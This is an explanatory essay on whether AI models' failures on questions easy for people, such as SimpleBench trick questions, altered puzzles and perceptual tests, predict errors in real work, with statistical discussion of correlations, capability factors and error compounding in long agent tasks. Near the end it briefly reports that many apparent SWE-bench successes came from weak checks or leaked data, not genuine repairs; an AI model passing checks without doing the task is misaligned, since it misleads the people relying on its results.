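# Whether AI failures on tasks easy for humans predict unreliability in real-world use

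## The question, the tests, and what "predict" can mean

Large language models learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text, and often images, and use them to write answers, software or analyses on request. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most new benchmarks are hard, because the leading models already do well on easier ones. A smaller group, called simple tests here, looks for model failures on questions that most people answer correctly without special training. Companies, hospitals and individuals who rely on models for real work need to know whether these failures predict problems in that work or can be ignored.

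GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, scored far higher on mathematics that is hard for people than on visual questions that people find easy. OpenAI, its developer, reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A month later, *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, described the model's results on 522 questions about pictures and video clips, such as whether a car will fit through the gap between parked cars. People scored 93.1%, while Astra scored 53.6%, the highest of the 25 models tested.

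It matters that both results come from the same model, since many popular contrasts compare different ones. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who points out that OpenAI's free voice mode fumbles silly questions while its paid coding model spends an hour restructuring a whole code base. These are different products, so a blunder in voice mode is weak evidence about the coding model.

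Some researchers have based workplace advice directly on simple failures. *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (2024) presented straightforward questions that well-regarded models of the time failed, and concluded that businesses need to keep a human in the loop when they use such models. That may be good advice, but failures on these questions do not establish it, because nobody had measured how the same models did at work.

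### Three kinds of simple test

A *trick question* is a simple question whose wording invites a wrong answer that a moment's thought rules out. An example is "I want to get my car washed and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash.

An *altered puzzle* is a well-known puzzle changed so that the familiar answer is no longer correct. In the river-crossing puzzle, a farmer has a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, his boat holds only one of them at a time, and he needs seven crossings. If he has only the goat, he needs one. A model that reproduces the familiar solution will have him make unnecessary crossings.

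A *perceptual test* is a simple question about an image. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, gives two examples. One picture shows coffee mugs, and the task is to count the ones in front with no steam rising from them (there are four). The other shows a neon sign, and the task is to list the colour of the third letter of each word. Models from several companies fail both.

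How researchers find such questions affects what a score on them means. Kelly and colleagues began with failures widely shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same types. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain, easy for people to solve, and surprising when a leading model failed it. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to send in more everyday questions that current models still get wrong. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the selection left out every question that all five models answered correctly every time. A score of 96% on the exam therefore does not imply a 4% error rate on easy questions in general, and the general rate is probably lower.

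### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is the standard example of a simple text-based test. Its questions cover space and time, social situations, and trick questions, which its team calls "linguistic adversarial robustness". According to the *SimpleBench* page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the test has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, so random guessing would score about 17%. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average. The standard prompt describes the model as an expert who always picks "the most realistic answer" and includes an instruction to think step by step. Users at work give no such hint, so the scores may overstate how well a model notices a trick without warning.

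The human baseline rests on little data. An early version of the site, *Simple Bench*, by the benchmark's author Philip, who makes the AI Explained videos, claimed that English speakers could reach 90% or more. The later figure of 83.7%, usually rounded to 84%, comes from nine people. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) reports that each of them answered 25 randomly drawn questions, which makes 225 answers for 213 questions, or about one per question. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the average would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. One answer per question also cannot show that any particular question is easy.

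| Model or comparison | SimpleBench score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10.7% | SimpleBench |
| Random guessing | 16.7% | one option in six |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 17.8% | SimpleBench |
| o1-preview | 41.7% | SimpleBench |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% | SimpleBench |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% | Tabbit |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% | Tabbit |
| Nine people | 83.7% | SimpleBench |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | Tabbit |

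GPT-4o mini scored below chance. A model that merely lacked the relevant knowledge would get about one question in six right by guessing. To do worse, it has to favor particular wrong options, as trick questions are designed to make it do.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest score in the table, 86.6% as of 8 September 2026. Tabbit, a browser company, copied that figure from the public leaderboard and warns that it could not recheck the original. The model's 2.9-point lead over the nine people is well inside the margin of error. There is also no independent check on the scores. Philip runs the models on his own, according to *Kimi K2-Thinking Simple Bench + AI Explained app*, an issue of his newsletter Signal to Noise, and Epoch AI takes its SimpleBench results directly from his site.

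Still, models went from the level of guessing to roughly the level of those nine people in about two years, so they fail text trick questions much less often in 2026 than they did in 2024. But GPT-6 Astra, which matches the human average on SimpleBench, falls about 40 points short of people on the picture and video questions of Humanity's Sixth Sense. A model can therefore do well on one kind of simple test and badly on another, so evidence about trick questions does not carry over to perceptual tests without further work.

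### What there is to predict

Psychologists who study hiring tests have long dealt with a similar problem. In their terms, the *criterion* is the outcome a test is meant to predict, such as job performance a year later, and *criterion validity* is how well the test scores predict it. A test can be reliable, interesting and hard to cheat on and still have low criterion validity. For simple tests of AI models, the criterion is the error rate in real work such as coding, analysis, medicine or multi-step tasks done with tools.

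That error rate is difficult to obtain, so researchers use approximations. One is GDPval, a set of 220 tasks that OpenAI built with professionals from 44 occupations. According to TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026), the company Artificial Analysis has models do these tasks with access to the web and a command line, then uses blind comparisons between pairs of finished documents to give each model a chess-style rating. In July 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 was rated 121 points above GPT-5.5, which under the usual chess conversion means its work won about two comparisons in three. An employer cannot tell from this rating how often either model's spreadsheets contain a wrong number.

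Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, came closer to the criterion by giving six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The result is informative about the state of the models, but because all six failed, there is no difference between them for any test, simple or hard, to predict. A useful criterion has to distinguish between the models, for example by counting the errors in each piece of work.

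### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that AI failures on tasks easy for humans predict unreliability in real-world use can mean any of four things. Each requires different data to test, and one can be true while another is false.

**(a) Models that fail more simple tests also fail more often at real work.** This claim is about differences between models. A buyer relies on it when all they know about a model is its score on a simple test. Testing it requires both the simple-test score and the error rate at work for each of many models.

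The usual summary of such data is a *rank correlation*, which compares the models' ranking on the test with their ranking at work. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on the test and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th at work. Four models have moved by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the standard formula (Spearman's) gives 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.80. Five models are too few to make even this high correlation convincing, because a random shuffle would do as well or better in 8 of the 120 possible orders.

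Rank correlations also ignore distances, so a gap of half a point between two models counts as much as a gap of thirty. The result also depends heavily on which models are included. A sample that runs from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5.1 covers two years in which models improved at many things, so its SimpleBench scores would correlate with almost any measure of progress. In a sample of the current leaders, the scores are so close that much of their order is noise.

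**(b) Within one model, the cause of a simple failure also causes errors in work tasks.** This claim is about a mechanism, so testing it takes an experiment, and comparing different models helps little. Suppose a model fails the car-wash question because it responds to the familiar form of a request and overlooks the detail that changes the answer. The same model should then make mistakes on a contract or a patient record that looks routine except for one unusual fact. To test this, a researcher would write pairs of work tasks that differ only in that fact and compare the model's error rates on the two versions.

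Analysing simple failures provides only half of this evidence. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* reports that researchers examined more than 8,500 wrong answers from the Humanity's Sixth Sense test and attributed 94% of them to visual details that the model had missed and 5% to faulty logic. Whether the same weakness causes failures in real work depends on the task. It might matter for reading scanned forms or charts and hardly at all for editing a text file.

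Claim (b) can be true even when claim (a) is false. If every model had the same weakness to the same degree, they would all make errors at work because of it, but the simple test would not show which models were better.

**(c) Simple tests show how often models make rare errors that ordinary accuracy hides.** This is Kelly and colleagues' main argument. They built their 544 questions in families of four, each with one question and three close variants. The top five models got between 96% and 98% right on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants. The best result was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

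Testing this claim requires many repeated attempts at the same task, from which one can estimate pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts succeed. A model that errs once in a hundred attempts and a model that errs once in a thousand may well get the same score on a test of 100 questions. Over a thousand attempts each, the expected difference is about ten errors against one. The researcher also needs repeated attempts at real tasks, because the error rate on questions chosen to trip models up may not resemble the rate on the routine steps of a job. Kelly and colleagues limited their exam to single questions and answers so that tools and surrounding software would not affect the results. This makes their measurement cleaner, but it doesn't show how the results relate to longer tasks.

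**(d) Simple tests add information beyond general capability.** Models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, a pattern that statisticians summarise as a general capability factor. A buyer can usually look up some measure of this factor before seeing a simple test. To be useful to that buyer, simple scores must improve on the prediction the buyer can already make, not just correlate with performance at work. The size of this improvement is the test's *incremental validity*. Testing for it requires three figures per model: the simple score, performance at work, and a measure of general capability that excludes the simple test.

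*Partial correlation* is the standard tool. It estimates how strongly two things would still correlate among models with the same general capability. Take some invented but plausible values. A simple test and job performance correlate at 0.70. The simple test correlates with general capability at 0.85, and job performance correlates with general capability at 0.80. Then:

partial correlation = (0.70 − 0.85 × 0.80) / √[(1 − 0.85²) × (1 − 0.80²)]

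= (0.70 − 0.68) / √(0.2775 × 0.36)

= 0.02 / 0.316

≈ 0.06

If general capability were the only thing connecting the simple test and the job, we would expect a correlation of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 between them. The observed correlation is 0.70, only 0.02 higher. The denominator puts this difference on the usual scale from −1 to 1 by adjusting for how much test and job performance still vary once general capability is held constant. The result is close to zero, even though most people would find a correlation of 0.70 impressive. General capability alone accounts for 64.0% of the differences in job performance between models, and adding the simple test raises this to 64.1%.

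The result is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. The partial correlation would be 0.22 if the observed correlation were 0.75 instead of 0.70, and −0.09 if it were 0.65. Real samples are rarely large enough to distinguish these cases. With 25 models, the number in the Humanity's Sixth Sense test, a partial correlation of 0.06 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.35 to 0.46, so the test could be useful, useless, or predictive in the wrong direction. A poor measure of general capability can also distort the result, usually by making the test look more useful than it is, because the simple score then reflects some of the capability that the measure missed.

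A partial correlation near zero would count against claim (d) but not against claim (b), since the cause that simple failures share with errors at work may be part of what general capability measures. The correlation could also be negative. The SimpleBench team suggested that GPT-4o scored surprisingly low because OpenAI had optimised it for industrial uses such as mathematics and coding, at the expense of broader reasoning. This is only a hypothesis, but if developers do face such a trade-off, then among models of equal general capability, those that do worse on trick questions could be better for writing software.

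## Arguments that simple failures matter, and arguments that they do not

People who think simple failures matter for real work usually hold claim (b), that the cause of the failure will also produce errors at work, or claim (c), that small errors will add up over a long job. Critics answer that the failures come from conditions professionals can avoid, from questions researchers chose to expose failures, or from skills developers had little reason to train. Each argument needs at least one premise about real work, usually the premise with the least evidence.

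### The shared-cause argument

The argument for claim (b) is that models fail altered puzzles because they answer the familiar version, and many work requests also look familiar but differ in one detail, so the same models will misread those requests too.

The scientist and author Gary Marcus defends a broad version of this view in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*. He argues, citing his own work from 1998, that neural networks handle cases similar to their training data well and cases outside it badly. His example is a study by Apple researchers of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs and may never place a larger disc on a smaller one. Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc version. Marcus concludes that nobody can apply such a model to a complex problem and expect it to work reliably.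 He also concedes that many people fail with eight discs, and that models will remain useful for coding, brainstorming and writing.

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) uses a much shorter problem. It gives models the number of brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers wrote four versions, each with a different pair of small numbers, and ran each version on each model at least 30 times per prompt. GPT-4o averaged 64.9% correct and Claude 3 Opus 43.1%, while most models scored well below 20%.

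Accuracy varied widely around these averages. GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never when she had four sisters and one brother, although both versions require the same reasoning. On the version with four sisters, the most common response was the wrong answer, four, so taking the majority answer over many attempts would not have helped. The models often gave confident explanations for their wrong answers. These results show that correct answers depended on details that should not matter, but they don't show that familiarity with some other text caused the errors.

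*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested familiarity more directly, using 97 well-known puzzles and a version of each that was edited slightly to make the answer obvious. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some mathematics. In the edited version there are 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, so these can pair off and all turn maroon. OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% of the originals and 74.2% of the easy versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 93.8% to 62.9%.

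The researchers then reworded 64 of the easy versions without changing their logic, for example by replacing the chameleons with football fans. All nine models did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 55% to 66%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. Since the logic was the same, resemblance to the famous originals must have caused some of the failures, but not all of them, because o3 still missed a fifth of the reworded questions.

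The premise about work is weaker. An altered puzzle changes one detail of a text that appears on many websites, but few work requests closely resemble such a well-known text. The argument is therefore most plausible for work built on templates, such as standard contracts. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* describes another study in which models did well on familiar tasks and struggled when the tasks became unfamiliar, but it notes that those tasks did not cover the full range of real-world use.

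The effect also seems to be shrinking. GPT-4o did 56 points worse on the easy puzzles than on the originals. It once proposed nine crossings for a farmer who had no need to cross the river, according to The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle*. The gap for o3 was 13 points, and on the 64 puzzles that the researchers later reworded, o3 did slightly better on the easy versions than on the originals.

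### The weakest-step argument

A long job consists largely of easy steps, such as opening the right file, copying a figure or noticing that a message has gone to the wrong person. If one uncorrected mistake can spoil the job, even a low rate of failure on easy steps makes long jobs unreliable. Malek and colleagues use this reasoning to explain some of their results, and *AgentRewind* (2026), a paper on a recovery system for agents, starts from the same concern. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) organises its survey of 1,547 papers around the gap between what a model can do in one step and what an agent can reliably finish over many.

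The calculation needs three numbers. Let *e* be the probability of an error at each step, *r* the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs, and *n* the number of steps. A step then leaves an uncorrected error with probability *e*(1 − *r*), and the probability that the whole job succeeds is

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

If errors are independent, an agent that makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs none of them has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If it repairs 90% of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.1% per step, and the chance of finishing with no uncorrected errors rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%.

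| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

*Each step has a 1% chance of error.*

In this formula, correcting 90% of errors has the same effect as making 90% fewer errors. A simple test with single questions and answers can estimate only *e*, and only if its questions resemble the steps of the job.

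The Tower of Hanoi arguably fits here better than under the shared-cause argument. Eight discs require at least 255 moves, so a model that made errors on only 0.3% of moves would have a 46% chance of solving the puzzle. The Apple study is also disputed. Malek and colleagues note that critics found unsolvable problems in it and suspected that it had ignored limits on the length of the models' answers.

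Their results provide some support for the argument. They asked models which of four assignments of true and false made a logical formula true, and lengthened the formulas by nesting them more deeply. As the maximum depth rose from 4 to 12, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 fell from 100% to 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers consider the longer formulas more tedious but no harder.

#### When the steps are not independent

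The formula unrealistically assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the agent repairs an error before it affects anything else. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how a small early mistake, such as a wrong ID or a missing filter, stays in an agent's tables and notes, and the agent treats it as correct in later steps.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that one error makes the next more likely. In one experiment, a model became less accurate after researchers inserted errors into the record of its earlier outputs. An early coding agent based on GPT-4 eventually succeeded at 90.5% of its edits, but at only 57.2% after a failed edit. The coding result is weaker evidence, because difficult edits are more likely both to fail the first time and to fail again.

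The formula can also be too pessimistic when errors are not independent. Suppose that all errors fall in one job out of ten, where the model gets 10% of steps wrong. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but about 90% of hundred-step jobs succeed, instead of the 37% the formula predicts. An employer therefore cannot work out how many jobs will fail from the average error rate alone.

#### How much do agents repair?

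To illustrate why repair matters, Wang and colleagues modeled an agent that can be on track, off track but recoverable, or past recovery. Raising the chance of getting back on track from zero to 25% per step increased the chance of avoiding irreversible failure over 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. They invented the values for the model's other probabilities.

The study also examined 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. In 72% of these runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but never fully removed the mistake.

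This looks like a repair rate close to zero, but the sample contains only failures. It excludes runs in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed, so we cannot estimate *r* from it. The researchers also used an AI model, Claude, to read and label the runs, and had not yet compared its labels with those of several human readers. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites further evidence that agents are poor at self-correction, from a benchmark on which they were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising errors from outside.

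Critics of the weakest-step argument may reply that engineers can raise the repair rate. *AgentRewind* lets an agent return to an earlier state after an error, which improved success rates with several models. But Wang and colleagues judged that going back would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again.

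*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) is the strongest counterexample. Its method completed the task by dividing it into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way. Under the formula, even a 50% chance of finishing a million steps without an error requires fewer than one uncorrected error in 1.4 million steps. Errors on easy steps therefore do not make every long task fail. However, the method requires work that can be divided into small, checkable pieces, and much office work is hard to divide this way.

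### The testing-conditions argument

Professional users can often avoid the causes of some simple failures. Software may split the text in a way that hides the relevant information from the model, or the user may require an immediate answer without reasoning or tools. If most professional work involves neither condition, these failures are weak evidence of how reliable models are in that work. Nezhurina and colleagues describe a related view in earlier research, that changing the prompt, trying repeatedly or having the model check its own answer often removed the failures.

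Letter counting is the clearest example of a simple failure that is a poor guide to performance in most office work. Before a model processes a text, software divides it into *tokens*, which are usually short words or parts of words, and converts each into a number. The model receives these numbers rather than the letters in a word like "strawberry". Malek and colleagues found that GPT-4o always counted correctly how often a word appeared in a short paragraph, but was right only 15% of the time when counting a single character. They suspect that tokens are the reason. A short program can count letters without error.

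The way models split text into tokens cannot explain their failures on the Alice question. Nezhurina and colleagues kept almost the same text but asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. Most models, including Command R+, which had failed the original every time, got close to 100% on all three questions. The total number of girls is also the answer to the original question. The models could evidently read the text, do the addition and work out that Alice is a girl.

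Lack of reasoning explains some of the failures, but not all of them. The averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus included results from a prompt that allowed only the final answer, so they may understate what the models could do if they wrote out their reasoning. However, accuracy still varied widely between versions of the problem when the prompt told models to think carefully and check their work.

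OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, scored close to 100% on a harder question about cousins, while GPT-4o scored below 20%. But on a question about two overlapping circles of colleagues, o1-preview's score ranged from below 60% to above 80% when the researchers changed a single number. Reasoning also did not reliably help models count letters. In Malek and colleagues' test with short paragraphs, o1 scored 100% and DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, scored 5%.

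Professional work also contains strings in which every character matters, such as part numbers and passwords. The same researchers replaced the single letters in their logical formulas with random 20-character strings. Models sometimes shortened the strings and then made copying errors. On the longest formulas in one task, o1's score fell from 75% to 62%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's stayed at 82%. Each figure is based on few problems, so o1's drop could be partly due to chance.

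The argument therefore works well for counting letters, but researchers need to check every other failure separately. They can do this by giving the same model the same question with the reasoning settings and tools that professionals use.

### The selection argument

Researchers often choose or design simple questions because models fail them, and the scores don't measure how often similar questions come up at work. Such a score therefore can't be read as an error rate for real work. Malek and colleagues say openly that they designed their adjustable tasks to be easy but tedious for people and, at high enough settings, impossible for leading models.

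Selection can also make a question look harder than it is. Humanity's First Exam, for example, required only one miss in 20 attempts to accept a question. A question that every model has a 2% chance of missing would have a 33% chance of getting in, even though the models would nearly always get it right if they tried it again.

To calculate how much a type of question adds to a model's error rate in real work, multiply the share of requests that contain it by the model's failure rate on it. On the altered puzzles, o3 failed about 26% of the time. If one work request in 1,000 contained a comparable trap, this would add about 0.03 percentage points to o3's error rate. If one in 20 did, it would add 1.3 points. The puzzles provide an estimate of the failure rate, but measuring how common such traps are requires a sample of real requests.

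Supporters of simple tests can reply that selection is less of a problem when comparing matched questions. The chameleon question and its football version have the same logic, so the difference in scores is evidence about the effect of wording, even if such questions are rare. Malek and colleagues also chose these puzzles because they were well known. The selection argument is therefore strong against treating a simple-test score as a general error rate, but much weaker against claim (b), which concerns the cause of the failures.

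Rare errors can also matter when a company uses a model at scale. If one in 1,000 requests contained a trap, a company handling a million requests a month would get about 258 errors a month at o3's failure rate. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does and how likely someone is to notice it.

### The training-priorities argument

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy compared a fumbling voice mode with a capable coding model while arguing that two groups are talking past each other, The Decoder reports. One group has tried the free version of ChatGPT and judges AI by its silly mistakes. The other pays for models such as GPT-5.4 Thinking or Claude Opus 4.6 and uses them with professional coding tools.

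The article and an earlier essay by Karpathy together attribute this split to training. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and works best when a computer can check them. A computer can check code and calculations, but casual conversation and business advice have no such clear measure. A model's skill at code can therefore improve quickly while its answers to casual questions lag behind. On this view, a failure on a casual question is weak evidence of how well the model writes code.

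Checkability cannot fully explain the lag, because many simple questions are easy to check. The answer to the Alice question is a single number, and a short program could write and mark any number of variations. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that training on their questions had affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released after they published the questions. It scored close to 40% on the cousins problem, while most other models scored below 20%. If their suspicion is right, developers can choose to train on such questions, so the lag depends on developers' priorities as well as on what they can check.

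The argument also applies only to some kinds of work. It gives a reason not to infer poor coding from poor conversation, but it doesn't show that models are reliable at consulting, writing or other work whose quality is hard to measure. If anything, it suggests that models will improve more slowly at such work.

Even in software, a model can pass a check without doing what the user wanted. Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of apparent successes on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, came from weak checks or leaked training data instead of genuine repairs. A model trained heavily on checkable code could still misread an unusual request if the checks don't cover it. The training-priorities argument therefore explains why models can improve at coding and casual questions at different speeds, but it does not rule out a weakness that affects both.

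### What would count for or against each argument

| Argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | Changing one detail in a routine work document causes many more errors, especially in models that fail altered puzzles | Models that fail altered puzzles handle routine and unusual documents equally well |
| Weakest step | Most failed long jobs begin with an uncorrected mistake on a step that people find easy | Most long jobs fail at hard steps, or agents repair nearly all their easy mistakes |
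| Testing conditions | The same model stops failing when it can reason and use tools as professionals do | The failures continue under those conditions |
| Selection | A random sample of work requests contains almost no comparable traps | Such traps are common in the sample, and models fail them about as often as they fail the test |
| Training priorities | Successive models make fewer coding errors but just as many errors on casual questions | Extra training on code alone also reduces errors on casual questions by a similar amount |

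## Correlations between simple tests and other tests across models

Leaderboards provide the most evidence on claim (a), that models which fail more simple tests also fail more often at work, and claim (d), that simple tests improve on predictions from general capability alone. Researchers have scored hundreds of models on dozens of tests, so it is easy to check how far the rankings agree. However, leaderboards contain only test scores and no records of errors at work. The closest they have to such records is scores on a handful of tests that imitate jobs.

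### How closely test rankings agree

In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 tests (15 according to its description of the method) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. The median was 0.79 for two tests in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for two tests in different categories. A model's rank on a reasoning test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test does.

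These figures describe tests in general. Epoch charts the correlation for each pair of tests but doesn't give the values for SimpleBench against tests of coding or agents in its discussion. The typical correlation is a poor estimate of those values because some tests correlate with the rest more strongly than others. Individual tests' correlations with Epoch's general capability index, which Epoch builds from the same tests, range from 0.46 to 0.96. Some pairs of tests also have as few as five models in common, too few to make even a high correlation convincing.

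### The general capability factor

Researchers usually look for a general capability factor with *principal component analysis*. This method gives each test a weight, then adds up each model's weighted scores. The weights are chosen so that the totals differ as much as possible between models. (The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always make the totals differ more.) This total is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that differs most between models while having no correlation with the first.

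With two tests on a common scale that correlate at 0.73, the first component is their sum and the second is their difference. The sum accounts for (1 + 0.73) / 2, or about 87%, of the variation between models. For *k* tests that all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With 12 tests and *r* = 0.79, this gives 81%. A large first component therefore shows only that the tests correlate strongly, not that one underlying ability causes the correlations.

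Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the scores behind Epoch's index. The first component captured about half of the variation, and its large weights were all positive. Epoch lists only the tests with the most weight on each component, so some cells below are empty.

| Test | What models do | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 0.30 | |
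| SimpleBench | Answer simple text questions | 0.27 | |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real software | 0.23 | |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics | 0.19 | −0.26 |
| The Agent Company | Do office tasks as an agent | | 0.42 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer | | 0.35 |
| VPCT | Predict simple physics from a picture | | −0.28 |

SimpleBench has slightly more weight on the first component than SWE-bench Verified, and models with high scores on science, mathematics and coding also tended to do well on SimpleBench. This supports a broad version of claim (a), in which performance on other tests stands in for performance at work. It is less encouraging for claim (d), because the more closely SimpleBench scores follow general capability, the less they can add to a measure of it.

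The weights are approximate because many models had no score on many of the tests. Epoch filled each gap with a weighted average of the five most similar models' scores, which probably makes the tests look more alike than they are.

#### The second component

The second component is only borderline significant. Epoch compared the size of each component with those it found in random data of the same shape, and only the first was clearly larger. On the second, agent tests have positive weights, while the hardest mathematics tests, VPCT and a test of video understanding have negative ones. Some negative weights are inevitable because the second component is uncorrelated with the first, which adds up all the main tests. The finding is therefore which tests have positive weights and which have negative ones.

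VPCT, a perceptual test, has a negative weight on the second component, which fits poorly with claim (d). Among models of equal general capability, those that did better as agents tended to do worse on VPCT, so a buyer who used VPCT to choose between them might pick the worse agent. But this pattern comes largely from the difference between two companies. The five highest-scoring models on the component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, which would explain the pattern even if perceptual ability and ability as an agent had no effect on each other. SimpleBench is not among the seven tests that account for most of the component's weight.

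#### One ability, or many that improve together

Epoch offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

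Test scores would look much the same in a deep world and a contingent one, but simple tests would be useful for different reasons. In a deep world, a low SimpleBench score would be evidence of a general weakness, and a developer could raise it only by making a better model. In a contingent world, a developer could raise the score by training a model on thousands of trick questions, without changing its coding ability. SimpleBench and coding scores would stay correlated only as long as developers kept improving both at similar rates.

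Epoch considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch suggests that a better check would be to give models an unusual test they have not seen in training and see whether their scores correlate with general capability.

Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *PetriBench*, ran something close to this check. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules, and engineers use it to model systems such as factories and communication protocols. The researchers generated new nets by computer and asked models, for example, whether a net could reach a state with no possible moves. Across 28 model configurations, the models' PetriBench ranking correlated at 0.94 with an index from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the GDPval comparisons.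 The 28 include near-duplicates, because the same model counts as a separate configuration at each setting, such as high or medium reasoning effort.

The result supports the deep world, at least for reasoning problems with exact answers. However, the first component's share of the differences between models fell from 91.7% on easy nets to 78.9% on hard ones. Koussios and colleagues conclude that harder problems bring out distinct strengths. Guessing may also have contributed to the drop, because half of the 36 configurations they list scored 28% or less on the hard nets, where guessing gives about 25%. Few people would find these questions easy, so the study concerns general capability and provides little evidence about simple tests.

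### Release date and model size

A wide range of model release dates inflates correlations between tests, since later models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes a skilled person. They cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025.

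Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how much of the agreement between tests comes from release date, using complete scores for 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the test. If the tests at these two extremes had nothing in common except release date, their scores would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58.

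To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each test's scores over time and kept only each model's distance from the line. The adjusted correlations measure whether models that are unusually good at mathematics for their date also tend to be unusually good at coding. The average correlation after this adjustment was 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. He gives 0.82 as the average before the adjustment, but a first component of 90% on five tests implies about 0.87, so the 0.82 probably comes from a separate set of eight tests that he also analysed. Most of the agreement remained after the adjustment, whether the starting average was 0.82 or 0.87.

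Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor in a large public collection of scores is mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many?* that removing the effect of size lowered Kearns's average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release date instead in his own analysis of 12 tests.

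| Analysis | Effect removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share | 90% | 77% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variation | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Zhu's result is uncertain. The drop was 14.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 33-point drop to a 5-point rise. Adjusting for date also removes some real differences in ability, because newer models are better.

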